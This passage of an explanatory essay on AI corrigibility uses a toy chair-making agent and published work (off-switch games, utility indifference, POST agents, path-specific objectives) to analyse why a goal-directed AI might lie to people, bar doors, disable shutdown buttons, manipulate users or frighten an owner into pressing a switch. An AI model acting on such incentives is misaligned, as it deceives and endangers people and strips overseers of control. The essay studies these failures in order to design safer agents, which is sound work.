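A large group can be easier to manipulate than to remove, or the reverse. The agent can tell one lie to a thousand people at once, while it may have to remove them one by one and alarm the rest as it goes. But a thousand people can also compare notes, and one person who checks the lie can expose it to everyone else.

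If people are building a rival agent, the first agent can avoid the competition by stopping them. It might instead be able to trick them into giving the new machine a copy of the first agent's stored goal, so that the machine would help it. Tricking the builders gains the first agent more than stopping them if the new machine would be good at making chairs, but it is also riskier, since they may find out and finish the machine with a different goal.

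People can also be useful to an agent for what they own, or even for what they are made of. Gallow quotes Bostrom's remark that, for an agent that only wants to calculate the digits of pi, humans might be threats and are certainly physical resources. The agent may be able to get people's wood or electricity by persuading them, but it would have to remove them to use their bodies as material.

### Trading or taking

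The agent may not need to manipulate or remove people. Benson-Tilsen and Soares report arguments by Mark Waser and J. Storrs Hall that trade and cooperation are also convergent goals, and that powerful AI systems would behave ethically to benefit from them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's own model allows for trade, but only while trade brings the agent more than force or other means would.

Suppose a neighbour has wood for 50 chairs and will trade it for the equivalent of 10 chairs. Trading leaves the agent 40 chairs ahead. Stealing leaves it ahead by 50 minus whatever it loses through the theft, so trading is better if that loss is more than 10. A lock on the woodshed, a watchful police force, a neighbour who fights back or the prospect of future trade can each raise the loss above 10. If the neighbour would otherwise sell the agent a load every month for ten months, trading is worth 400 chairs,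 and a single theft that ends the deliveries is worth at most 50.

The argument for trade often relies on *comparative advantage*, the principle that two parties can both gain from specialising even if one of them is better at everything. This shows that trading can be better than leaving each other alone, but not that it is better than taking the other party's resources. If the agent can seize the whole forest and keep it, the neighbour's future deliveries no longer give it a reason to trade with her. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept Waser's view only for a machine that is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

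An agent that depends on trade may even have a reason to change its own final goals. Bostrom notes that it can miss good deals if others don't trust it to keep its commitments. It might therefore make keeping them a final goal and let others verify the change. The workshop agent can't rewrite the letter, but it could rewrite its stored goal this way if the extra trade would bring more chairs. It has this reason only while people have something it needs and can't take, and only if they can inspect its code.

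Some critics expect powerful agents to ignore people because resources are so abundant elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares attribute this view to the physicist Frank Tipler and reply that an agent would leave the Earth alone only if stripping it would use more resources than it yields. They cite an estimate that each square metre of land receives about ten million joules of sunlight a day, with about a hundred million more stored in living matter. Their reply is reasonable for an agent that can work everywhere at once, but an agent with few machines and little time would also have to consider what those machines could gain somewhere richer.

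Gallow also objects when people tell him that acquiring power would have only small drawbacks for a superintelligent agent. He replies that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so anyone who calls the drawbacks small is already assuming something about its desires. This is a good objection when the desires are unknown. But for an agent with the chair letter, the only drawbacks are losing chairs and incurring the penalties in the letter, and the agent loses fewer chairs if it is better at picking locks.

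### How little the goal has to care

Thorstad's main objection is to the last premise. He has plenty of uses for money, but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Similarly, an agent could find power useful for many of its goals and still refuse to harm people to get it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne discuss, with some sympathy, the related objection that a state that seeks power need not destroy its competitors, since it may give at least modest weight to the welfare of people in other countries.

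Benson-Tilsen and Soares's third theorem shows that modest concern for people protects them only if their loss, by the goal's measure, would be greater than what the agent could gain elsewhere. The 30 points for the owner's house were too few to stop the agent from taking the beams. States' restraint isn't all due to concern for foreigners, because states also face armed neighbours and the damage of war.

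Thorstad answers that designers choose the weights. In the universe of cells, they could give the region where people live a large weight, and the agent would then bring resources into it. The agent would no longer burn the region as fuel, but it would still turn nearly every usable cell there into a 1, whether or not the people living there like 1s. If the goal misdescribes what is good for people, giving their region a large weight can be as bad for them as giving it a small one.

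He also finds it implausible that an agent clever enough to overpower humanity would fail to see why it shouldn't. When he asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it rejected the idea of giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. This suggests that a model can understand which shortcuts people would reject, but its answer about an imaginary case is weak evidence of what it would do. Understanding also wouldn't be enough to restrain an agent whose utility comes only from a letter. Such an agent could explain perfectly why the owner deserves her key and still change the lock if the letter gave no utility for respecting her.

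One of Thorstad's suggested fixes is to have the agent estimate how likely people would be to judge an act morally non-catastrophic, and reduce the act's utility when that probability is low. If "people" means those now alive, the agent gains by making them more tolerant, so designers would have to set that judgement in advance, as with the letter.

Thorstad argues against the claim that many kinds of agent would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently, and he is right that the theorems don't establish it. But the five premises can all be true of much smaller acts. For the agent with the chairs, they only need to hold for one owner and one door. If the owner's letter gave even a few points for keeping her key, the last premise would be false.

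## What the fixed goal says about living people, and what the agent does not yet know

Someone who would give up a few points for the owner's key would presumably give up many more for her life. This suggests the best reply to the argument about obstacles and resources. Hardly anyone wants an AI to kill or imprison people to complete its task, and there is no reason to think the frozen people were different. If the goal is to do what they would have wanted, an agent that poisons the owner fails at that goal, so the designers don't need a separate rule against poisoning.

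All of the designs allow the goal to include concern for living people. The letter's writer can state that concern in the letter. Christiano's imagined person remembers her friends and can build her concern for them into the utility function. The user in QACI can return a score close to 0 for any action that hurts people. If they give this concern enough weight, the fifth premise of the argument is false.

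### What the goal would have to contain

An agent that gets points only for people's safety could take away their freedom by keeping everyone in a comfortable building with good food and no tools. Points for freedom of movement would rule that out, but people who can go wherever they like may still be unable to stop the agent. The owner needs to be able to stop it when she wants to close the workshop.

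A frozen person might deliberately leave that power out. She may trust the conclusions she reached after centuries of reflection more than the first impressions of whoever holds the key. If her judgement is good enough to define the goal, it is hard to explain why she should let people who have had less time to think overrule her.

The goal also has to give people enough weight. With the order for a hundred chairs, working openly was worth 82 to the agent and barring the doors 94.1, a difference of 12.1. Suppose there is a probability p that the goal also values people's safety, and that disabling them would then lose V points. Barring the doors is now worth 94.1 − pV, so the agent leaves the doors open only if

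pV > 12.1

If V is 1,000, any p above 1.21 per cent is enough for the agent to work openly, so it still does when it is 98 per cent sure its letter is only about chairs.

The agent could instead tell everyone that an inspector has closed the building. Suppose the lie keeps out as many people as barred doors would and wastes time worth 5 chairs, the same as the damage to the locks. If the goal values people, deceiving them loses 10 points. Lying is worth 94.1 − 10p, which is 84.1 even when p is 1.

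| Probability that the goal values people | Work openly | Disable people | Lie to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82 | 94.1 | 94.1 |
| 1% | 82 | 84.1 | 94.0 |
| 2% | 82 | 74.1 | 93.9 |
| 50% | 82 | −405.9 | 89.1 |
| 100% | 82 | −905.9 | 84.1 |

Whatever probability this agent assigns to the goal valuing people, it is not honest with them. As that probability rises, the agent stops disabling people but continues to lie to them.

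The numbers are invented, but people commonly rank these acts in this order. Most would rather be lied to about an inspector than be killed, and many excuse a lie told for a good cause. A goal taken from ordinary human values could therefore include an enormous penalty for killing and a modest one for deception. The agent in the example still manipulates people because the penalty is smaller than the 12.1 points it gains by doing so.

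The thresholds depend on how many points the agent would lose if the goal values people. If lying would lose it 20 points, the agent lies unless the probability p that the goal values people is above 60.5 per cent. If lying would lose it 1,000, the threshold is 1.21 per cent, the same as for disabling people. Milder ways of disabling people may lose it fewer points. If a lockout would lose it only 50, the agent leaves the doors open only when p is above 24.2 per cent. A bigger job raises every threshold. With an order for a thousand chairs and the same odds of interference, barring the doors gains the agent 166 points, so if disabling people would lose it 1,000, it still disables them unless p is above 16.6 per cent.

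V also depends on how the designers put different readings of the goal on one scale. Multiplying every number in the safety-minded reading by ten does not change which actions are best under that reading, but it makes V ten times larger and the threshold ten times smaller. Readings can also offset each other. Suppose the agent assigns a 2 per cent probability to a letter in which people's safety is worth 1,000, and 1 per cent to a letter in which keeping visitors out is worth 1,000. The expected net loss from barring the doors is then 10, and the agent bars them.

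### Guessing the answer, and waiting for a better one

Nobody can run centuries of imagined reflection to find out what p is. Christiano later worried that an AI capable of acquiring power might not be able to reason about his 2012 definition at all. Orthogonal, a research organisation that regards QACI as its best candidate for a formal goal, accepts a similar gap between the goal and what an AI can compute. It wants a goal that would lead an oracle with unlimited computing power to act well, and then an AI with limited computing power that pursues the goal well enough. Orthogonal also expects this AI to leave its makers' control and improve itself, so they couldn't correct a bad guess about the goal.

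A rough guess may be enough to prevent the worst acts. An agent that has read a few novels and newspapers can tell that a person modelled on a real human brain would probably object to a massacre, and it needs to be only a little over 1 per cent sure of this to be deterred. It is harder to tell whether she would mind the agent lying about an inspector to get the chairs finished. The agent's guess is therefore less reliable about manipulation than about killing, which the stakes already deter.

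Even the easy guess depends on the imagined person still resembling the people in the novels. Christiano's second worry about his early definition was that it relies on hypothetical humans who are very unlike real ones and might reach bad, or at least different, conclusions. After a few centuries alone with enormous computers, the imagined person may no longer think that living people matter, and an agent that guessed this correctly would then stop protecting them.

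An agent that expects to learn more about its goal later has a reason not to act irreversibly now. Suppose p is 1 per cent and V is 1,000. Barring the doors at once is worth 84.1, more than the 82 from working openly. But suppose the agent will know for certain by noon whether people's safety counts under the letter, and barring the doors then would still bring half the gain. If it waits, it has a 99 per cent chance of ending with 88.05 and a 1 per cent chance of ending with 82, an average of about 88. It therefore leaves people alone all morning, even though p is below the threshold.

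In 99 cases out of 100, it then bars the doors at noon. The prospect of learning more protects people only until the agent has learned it, and it protects them best against death, which nobody can reverse. The protection is weaker against locked doors and lies, because the agent can unlock a door or admit to a lie once it finds out that the letter forbids locking people in or lying to them.

Uncertainty also gives the agent a reason to keep its options open. It doesn't know whether the smudged word is "oak" or "ash", but it will need money and time in either case, and it would lose both if it were shut down. So its uncertainty can make it want to hide the switch from the owner, even though it also makes it reluctant to kill her.

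### Living people as evidence

The owner may be able to tell the agent what it doesn't know, which gives it a reason to keep her involved. *The Off-Switch Game*, by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, models this reason. A robot is considering an action that may be good or bad for a human, and its goal is to do what is good for her. It can act at once, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. If it waits, she can let it act or switch it off.

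In the workshop, the agent might consider cutting up an old table for its wood. It gives a 60 per cent chance that this is worth 10 by the standard of the letter and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the owner knows the answer and stops the agent whenever the action is bad, waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the agent would lose 4 points by disabling its switch.

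Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational human, waiting is never worse for the robot than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. A robot that is certain which it is gains nothing by waiting, and waiting is as good as the alternatives only if the human is perfectly rational.

People make mistakes, and a small extension of the table example shows the effect. Let q be the agent's probability that cutting up the table is good, and let e be the owner's chance of judging wrongly in either case. Waiting is worth 10(q − e) and acting at once is worth 10(2q − 1), so waiting is better than acting when

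1 − q > e

The agent asks its owner only while it is more likely to be wrong than she is. At 60 per cent confidence, it asks if she is wrong less than 40 per cent of the time, but at 99 per cent confidence, it asks only if she is wrong less than 1 per cent of the time.

The paper gives a more general formula for a robot whose beliefs about the action's value U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

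Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(C)

Here Δ is how much better waiting is than the robot's next best option. π(U) is the chance that the human lets the robot proceed, and π′(U) is how steeply that chance rises as the action gets better. P(C) is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to wait when it has more doubt or the human is more discerning, and less when it has a strong opinion or she often overrules it for no good reason. In one of the paper's examples, a self-driving car takes a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch.

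*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the special assumptions about the robot's beliefs and the human's mistakes, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that making the robot more doubtful than the evidence warrants, so that it always asks, makes it less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

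An agent with a fixed goal has less reason to defer than the robot in the game. The robot's goal is to do what the living human wants, so her decision to switch it off is evidence about that goal. The workshop agent works for what its author wrote yesterday. It has to count any honest change of mind since then as an error, which raises e. A stranger who never met the author has a high e from the start.

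As long as the agent needs the owner's evidence, it has a reason not to mislead her about the table, because misleading her would make her answer useless. That reason doesn't apply to lies about other subjects, such as an inspector who will keep her out once she has answered.

The game also assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop that assumption. In their main example, a person wants to delete some files, and only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. Her AI assistant has code that works on only one version, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and both parties share the payoff:

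| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the best she can do is refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average of 1. If the assistant instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75, with her answers for each version unchanged. The assistant shares her goal and she makes no mistakes, but the best plan for both of them includes bypassing her switch.

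Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant can always defer if the human knows everything it knows, and never needs to defer if it knows everything she knows. Between those extremes, giving the human more information or the assistant less can make the assistant defer less often. Designers therefore can't assume that an agent will defer more to better-informed overseers.

### When the agent has learnt what people can tell it

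*The Off-Switch Game* assumes that the robot can learn about its goal only from the human's decision, which the paper calls an important limitation. If the robot has other sources of information, it may disable the switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide for itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has developed this into an argument known as the problem of *fully updated deference*.

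Suppose the smudged word in the letter could be "chairs", "stools" or "benches", with equal probability. The agent can make 100 of any one of them, and only the right product scores. If it picks at random, it expects about 33 points. The owner knows the word but works more slowly, so if the agent lets her switch it off and take over, it expects 60. That is better than guessing, but the agent can score higher by staying on, spending the morning watching which drawings she takes out, and then making the right product itself. If it loses 10 points by watching first, it scores 90.

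The agent can see this at breakfast. It has a reason to resist shutdown even before it finishes learning, because if it were switched off now, it would lose the 90 points it expects to earn once it has learnt the word. By evening, it has nothing more to ask her.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the argument with an imagined AI that aims to cover the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The AI isn't sure which colour that is, so it has a reason to care what people tell it, but once it knows, it makes the paperclips.

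The question-and-answer post *Am I understanding the problem of fully updated deference correctly?* separates learning what people value from having a goal that makes the agent care about it. Learning is the easier step, since it only means learning more about the world, and even an agent with the wrong goal would do it because the knowledge is useful. If the designers have defined the goal correctly, an agent that finishes learning is harmless, because it has learnt that people should be safe and free. The argument applies to designers who hope that uncertainty will protect them when the definition is wrong.

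*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* shows how a small mistake can have this effect. Carey describes a game in which a safe action is worth 1 and a risky one is worth 2 − 52θ. θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the human knows which. In one case out of ten, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus, so the AI system values the risky action at 2 + 52θ. A faulty system prefers that action whatever θ is, so the human can't change its choice by telling it about θ. In 5 per cent of games, it takes the risky action when θ is 1 and loses 50. Those losses lower the average by 2.5, and no game is worth more than 2, so the average is negative whatever the human does.

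Giving her a shutdown button doesn't help, because the faulty system treats her instruction as advice about θ, but hard-coding obedience to the button does. She can then ask for the safe action and press the button, which scores 1 with a sound system and 0 with a faulty one, for an average of 0.9. But if a route bypasses the button, the faulty system takes it, because it is uncertain about θ but not about the plus sign.

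One might hope that the agent never finishes learning what a person wants, and in some cases it can't. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that if every action that suits her true goal also suits some other goal, an AI watching her behaviour can't raise its confidence in the true goal past a limit that is below 1, even if she chooses perfectly rationally. For example, an owner who wants oak chairs and an owner who wants chairs of any kind might both pick up the same oak plank.

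However, doubt that no evidence can remove doesn't give the agent a reason to defer. The agent averages over the goals that remain possible and pursues the average as if it were a known goal. If the agent could learn nothing about the goal from people's behaviour, it would have even less reason to leave decisions to them. Uncertainty protects people only if they know something relevant that the agent can learn only by letting them decide.

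A fixed goal makes that condition harder to meet over time. Yesterday's letter never changes, so the owner can know only a limited amount about it, and each answer she gives leaves the agent less to ask. If the agent's goal were instead to give her whatever she wants, she would keep producing new evidence for as long as she lived.

### Giving up the physical world, or defending the people in it

Two proposals are nearly opposite on what should happen to living people while an AI pursues a goal of this kind. Leake has suggested an *insulated goal-program*, in which the AI's only goal is to run a certain program exactly as written. The program might contain a virtual society, or simulated researchers with unlimited time to work out how to make AI safe. Because the AI gains nothing by altering the program, whoever writes it doesn't have to defend its contents against a much cleverer opponent.

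The AI still needs computers to run the program, and Leake expects it to turn everything that exists into computing hardware. Leake accepts this, hoping that people, or at least their values, will survive inside the program. The program could take in a description of the world from before the AI changed it, and quantum computers might make it possible to simulate the Earth again.

Under this design, all the living people die, unless a simulated copy counts as survival. The frozen people are as safe as they would be under any other design. The design makes the fifth premise true, because the goal gives no weight to anything outside the program. The proposal also assumes that people care only about what they experience. Someone who wants the actual forest to exist would lose it even if the simulation were perfect.

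Christiano took the other direction in the 2021 report *Eliciting latent knowledge*, which is about how to get an AI to answer questions honestly about what it knows. One section assumes this problem is solved and uses the AI's answers to define a utility function. That is a large assumption, given what Friedl and colleagues have since proved about training on human labels.

The definition starts with a person alive today. With the help of the AI's honest answers, she looks at the futures it is considering and picks a delegate, the person she would most trust to decide for her. This is usually a version of herself from the next day. She judges only simple things, such as whether this later self is safe and has had dinner. The delegate then picks another delegate in the same way, and so on for a very long time. The AI chooses the action it predicts the last delegate would like best.

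The AI only has to keep people safe, acquire influence that will be useful whatever they decide, and use it for them once they have worked out what they want. It can do this without predicting the last delegate's opinions in detail. The people who define the goal are ordinary people in the real world, with an AI to defend them, and their survival is part of the process. The report assumes that keeping them safe and fairly happy is easy even while the AI competes for resources. If it were hard, the AI might have to choose between protecting them and gaining influence on their behalf.

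But unlike a goal in a sealed letter, this one can be influenced by the AI, because the delegates' opinions depend on what happens to them, which the AI affects. *Eliciting latent knowledge* points out that making future people delighted with the result might be much easier than earning money for them in a competitive economy. It proposes to *decouple* the people who judge a future from the people who live in it. An owner from one possible future judges another, using the AI's honest predictions of what would happen there. Lying to the people in a future then doesn't improve that future's score.

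The report also considers manipulation that nobody can detect. A brilliant marketer shows a woman a ten-second advertisement, and five years later she decides to devote her life to paperclips and can't find anything wrong with her reasoning. Before watching it, she would have been indifferent between this advertisement and many others, and almost all the versions of her who watched the others think devoting her life to paperclips is a bad idea. The AI can therefore discount the version who chose paperclips without understanding how the advertisement changed her mind. However, this method could also discount good judgement. If people reason well only in normal air, and slowly go mad in most of the other atmospheres that the AI considers, the sane version is the exception. The report suggests a presumption in favour of the conditions people are adapted to.

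Christiano later described a further difficulty. The AI has a reason to gather resources because a person in some possible future can report that it failed to get her what she wanted, which counts against the plan that led there. But she may look for signs that her future is the one that will actually happen, and prefer it for that reason. If she suspects that complaining would prevent her future from happening, she may claim to be satisfied, and the AI then has no incentive to gather anything for her. He saw a risk that designers could not restore this incentive without giving up the decoupling, which would give the AI a reason to manipulate people into being easy to please.

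## Designs that also target the incentives over living people

The workshop agent can't change the letter the author wrote yesterday, but an arrow still runs from its decision to the living author. A designer can't remove that influence from the world, but can delete the arrow from the calculation that scores the agent's plans. The agent could still send her home with a story about a burst pipe, but that plan would score no better than if she had stayed.

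Farquhar and colleagues show that designers already use this operation to protect a goal's inputs. For example, Armstrong and colleagues define a child's career by what its mother would have said under a default policy, so they score plans as if the child's real behaviour had no effect on the goal. Other designs do the same with a user's opinions, a pedestrian's position or a button that stops the machine.

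### Clicks from the user as she was

A *recommender* is a program that chooses which posts a person sees on a social media site. If it is rewarded for every click, it can gain by changing the person. Carey and colleagues suggest, for example, that a more emotional user may be easier to predict. Posts will affect opinions whatever the designers do, so Carey and colleagues' redesign removes the link between the changed opinions and the reward. The recommender is rewarded for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, so changing her opinions does not increase its reward.

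Koen Holtman gives an example of a drawback of this approach. A recommender shows a user five posts in order, and she leaves at the first one she doesn't click. She has a 50 per cent chance of clicking any post about cats. She has only a 40 per cent chance of clicking the first post about pandas, but reading it makes her so fond of pandas that she clicks every panda post after it. Five panda posts therefore bring 0.4 × 5 = 2 clicks on average, and five cat posts bring about 0.97. The redesigned recommender leaves her new fondness out of its calculation, so it predicts only about 0.66 clicks for the pandas and shows her cats. The site loses about one click per visit. The user might also have been glad to discover pandas, but the redesign doesn't distinguish between changes of opinion she would welcome and those she wouldn't.

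Holtman points out that the user's opinions will still change if every available post would change her mind about something. The redesign also requires knowing what she thought before the recommender influenced her. Carey and colleagues suggest using a model that treats posts as independent of one another, or one trained by showing each user a single post. Holtman replies that posts aren't independent in practice, and that one post per user leaves very little data to learn from.

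### When one variable stands in for another

Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman found a deeper problem and illustrate it with a mobile game. An agent picks an opponent for each new player and earns a reward for whatever the player then buys. It can send a skilled opponent with a plain longsword, or an equally skilled one with a flaming sword that costs more and works no better. The new player loses either way, but if the opponent had the flaming sword, the player concludes that the sword decided the fight and buys one.

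The redesign used for the recommender also works here. The agent is now rewarded for the purchases it predicts the player would make if she still ranked the weapons as she did before the fight. She knew then that the two swords were equally good, so the agent predicts that she will buy the cheaper longsword whichever opponent it sends, and it gains nothing by sending the one with the flaming sword.

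Armstrong and Gorman then replace the flaming sword with a flaming mace. A player who loses to a mace thinks more highly of maces, but she has also begun to learn how to use one. Under the redesign, the agent must predict what she would buy with her new skill and her old opinion, a combination that no player in its data has had. The data fit equally well whether players bought maces because they thought highly of them or because they had learnt to use them. An agent that has settled on skill as the explanation predicts that she will buy the mace even with her old opinion. It therefore sends the mace to every new player, as it would have without the redesign.

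More data can make things worse, because the few players who might pick up the skill without changing their opinion are likely to be unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who never notices how powerful the weapons are and buys the mace for its looks. The agent would then base its plans for every player on this artist.

In reply, the designers agreed that an agent can affect a variable it has no incentive to control. They had added "instrumental" to the term "control incentive" to separate it from control as a side effect. Armstrong thought the danger went beyond side effects, because the agent can learn to behave as if it were manipulating the player on purpose. The player ends up with the overpriced mace in both cases, so she would notice no difference.

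Holtman found the example strange, because the redesign was never meant to stop the agent from maximising purchases. If designers dislike what the agent does through the player's skill, they can fix her skill at its original value as well. They can do the same for any other channel they find, but each fix makes the agent worse at selling weapons. He says that if they keep doing this, it would eventually be easier to pick opponents with a random number generator.

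### Leaving part of the world out of the score

Farquhar and colleagues generalise the redesign. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm on purpose. A person's political views are delicate because there is no agreed way to rank them, and it may be wrong for a designer to write a ranking. A share price can also be delicate, because the law may forbid anyone to influence it deliberately.

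A *path-specific objective* counts only the utility that reaches the agent by approved paths. The designer picks a default action and estimates how the delicate part of the world would develop if the agent took it. Each plan is then worth what it would achieve if the delicate part developed that way and everything else responded to the plan as it really would. The default can come from a policy the designer trusts, from a rule about how people usually change, or, most crudely, from freezing the delicate part as it is now.

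In the workshop, the agent with the order for a hundred chairs expected 82 from working openly and 94.1 from barring the doors. Suppose the designer marks people's interference as delicate and makes open work the default. Barring the doors then scores only 77, because the score is calculated as if people still came in on 20 days in a hundred, so the agent works openly. Actual expected output is 12.1 lower than if the agent had barred the doors.

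The result depends on which variables she marks. If she marks only people's intentions, barring the doors is again worth 94.1. The bars stop people from acting on their wish to come in without changing the wish itself, so the benefit still counts toward the score through a path she hasn't blocked. A design that protects people's minds from manipulation can therefore leave the agent free to lock them out. Farquhar and colleagues list the choice of variables among their unsolved problems, along with the difficulty of observing beliefs and the ethical question of what should count as delicate. Experiments also can't generally measure these path-specific effects over more than one step, so designers need a simulation or further assumptions.

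They tested the method on a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who got good recommendations came back more often, which the designers approved of. Users also grew more interested in whatever they saw. Treating preferences as delicate slowed this drift in preferences without meaningfully harming accuracy or affecting how users' loyalty developed.

Users' preferences still drifted. Even a recommender that chose articles at random shifted them a little, because users always grew fonder of what they saw. An accurate recommender shifted them faster, because it kept showing people the topics they already liked. It therefore narrowed users' tastes even though it had no incentive to do so. Farquhar and colleagues describe a more harmful case, in which the content that most interests a user also happens to radicalise her.

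### A stop button that does nothing in the plan

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) applies the same idea to people who want to stop a machine. Its agent uses two models. The *learning world* represents the agent's real surroundings, including a stop button that works. The *planning world* is a deliberately inaccurate copy in which the agent keeps acting after someone presses the button. The agent finds the best action in the planning world and performs it in the real world.

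The button does nothing in the planning world, so the agent has no direct reason to guard it. Holtman argues that only the agent in the planning world has the goal, and the button is harmless there. The real agent just copies that agent's actions. Holtman therefore rejects the objection that a clever enough agent would see through the arrangement and remove the button to get more of what it wants, because it confuses the two agents.

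He separates *direct incentives* to interfere with the button, which the design removes, from *indirect incentives*, which can remain. Suppose the agent's goal is to make paperclips, and it considers threatening to kill everyone who won't help. In the planning world the button can't stop the agent, but the people there think like real people, so they believe it works and would press it rather than give in. The threat is therefore more likely to succeed if the agent first blocks access to the button.

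If people would always reach the button first, the agent loses this incentive too. For cases where they might not, Holtman adds two automatic stops. One is a timer, and the other switches the agent off if its expected utility rises above a set limit, since an agent that expects to succeed at coercing everyone will probably expect a great many paperclips. He doesn't claim that any of this eliminates the risk, and he recommends several independent safeguards in the hope that they won't all fail together.

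Another of Holtman's agents plans only a fixed number of steps ahead. It has no reason to spend a month winning the owner's trust to exploit it later, though it may still tell a lie that benefits it within the hour. The drawback is that it also never takes on work whose benefits come only after its planning horizon. He mentions a further advantage, that humans could exploit this short-sightedness if they ever had to fight the agent.

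### Compensation for being switched off

Armstrong proposed *utility indifference* in 2010. The designers add points to the agent's score to make up for what it would lose by being switched off, instead of hiding the button's effect from its plans. At noon, the chair-making agent expected to finish 60 more chairs if it kept running and none if the author switched it off, so it barred the door, which lost it 5 points. If the designers add 60 points whenever she switches it off, it expects 60 points with the door open, whatever she does, and 55 with the door barred, so it leaves the door open.

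The compensation for being switched off has to exactly match the value of running. If a neighbour drops off wood for two more chairs, running is worth 62 and being switched off is still worth 60, so the agent will again resist if doing so loses it less than 2. If the saw breaks, running is worth less than 60, and the agent has a reason to get itself switched off. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, describes two theorems, one of them from a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and colleagues, which show that this problem is general. Under conditions that look innocuous, an agent is neutral about shutdown only when running and stopping are exactly equally good, so a slight change in the value of either one ends its neutrality.

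A formula that recalculates the payment can keep the agent indifferent to shutdown, but Thornley reports further failures that Soares and colleagues identified. An agent that plans as if nobody will switch it off has no reason to keep the switch working. If the cable from the button runs through a plank it needs to saw, it has no reason to avoid cutting the cable too. It might also build other machines to help it, and those might resist shutdown even though the agent itself doesn't.

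Soares and colleagues call another failure *managing the news*. Suppose a lorry has an even chance of bringing wood this afternoon. The agent will make 60 chairs if it comes and 20 if it doesn't, an average of 40. Suppose also that if the agent is shut down, it receives a score equal to its average in the cases where it keeps running. If the agent gets the author to switch it off whenever the lorry doesn't come, it keeps running only when the lorry does come. Its average in those cases is 60, so it also receives 60 when it is shut down. One way to arrange this is to start a small fire when the lorry doesn't come, so that she runs in and presses the button. The score for shutdown was supposed to remove the agent's interest in whether she presses the button, but it gives the agent a reason to frighten her into pressing it.

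In response to the problem with maces, Armstrong and Gorman point to an earlier version of the idea that avoids correlated variables. The designers let a random future event determine what happens, and have the agent plan as if that event will come out a particular way. Nothing the agent does today is correlated with the event, so nothing can serve as a proxy for it. A living person can't replace the random event, because her decisions are correlated with almost everything the agent does around her.

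### Preferences only between lives of the same length

Thornley tries to remove the knife edge. His agent has preferences only between possible futures in which it runs for the same length of time. He calls this POST, short for "preferences only between same-length trajectories".

Having no preference between two things differs from finding them exactly equal. In Thornley's ice cream example, someone may have no preference between pistachio and mint, or between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet still prefer mint with chips to plain mint. These preferences can't be represented by giving each flavour a number. Adding chips doesn't make the person prefer mint to pistachio, and two more chairs likewise don't make the POST agent prefer a longer life.

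Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent with no preference chooses at random. To train an agent to do this, he gives it less reward for repeatedly choosing lives of the same length, and prevents it from remembering which lengths it chose before. He and his co-authors report that the method works well on the simple learning agents they tested.

A capable agent will never be quite certain when somebody will switch it off, so each of its real options gives some probability to every length. Thornley proves that under plausible further conditions, the agent won't pay anything to make one length more likely than another. In his example, an agent that makes paperclips can allow shutdown or spend one paperclip's worth of effort on resisting it:

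| | Paperclips if shut down early | Paperclips if shut down late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allows shutdown | 1 (90% likely) | 3 (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| Resists shutdown | 0 (10% likely) | 2 (90% likely) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. The POST agent allows it, because when it compares the options at each trajectory length, allowing shutdown yields one more paperclip. It acts as if it can't affect when shutdown comes, but not as if shutdown will come soon, so it can still invest for the long term. It ignores the real probability of shutdown at each moment, but designers can scale its utilities so that it acts as if early shutdown had whatever probability they choose. Thornley counts this as an advantage over the designs of Armstrong and Holtman, whose agents act as if nobody will ever switch them off, and so make long-term investments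 even when shutdown will almost certainly come before those investments pay off.

The agent may still accidentally stop people from switching it off, for instance by building a factory on top of the only shutdown button. Thornley proposes having several buttons. He admits that his agents can manage the news, but expects the effort required to deter them in most cases. When they do resist shutdown, he argues, they will do so openly and with few resources, because hiding it would mean using extra resources to run for longer.

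Neutrality about shutdown also makes the agent reckless. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent wants its user's bank balance to grow. It can earn $1 honestly and almost certainly keep running, or steal $2 and almost certainly get switched off. If it keeps running, it will make another $100, so working is worth $100 on average and stealing only $3. But stealing brings in one dollar more whether or not the agent is switched off, so the POST agent steals. The threat of shutdown would restrain an ordinary agent, but it doesn't restrain this one. Thornley replies that people can then switch it off and retrain it to care about the law, and that they get as many attempts as they need. This is a reasonable answer for a theft of $2, but less comforting if the reckless act kills someone.

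This neutrality covers only one of the ways people can interfere with the agent. Thornley defines shutdown as the arrival of a particular signal, so that a litter-collecting robot, for example, will still avoid being run over. The agent therefore still has a reason to prevent anything else that would stop it from working. When the workshop's owner locks up at five o'clock, she leaves the agent in the dark with an unfinished cabinet but sends no signal, so it has the same reason as before to change the lock. Designers could wire the lock to send the signal, but they can't arrange for a signal every time someone withholds wood, warns the customers or builds a rival machine.

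### People's power as the goal

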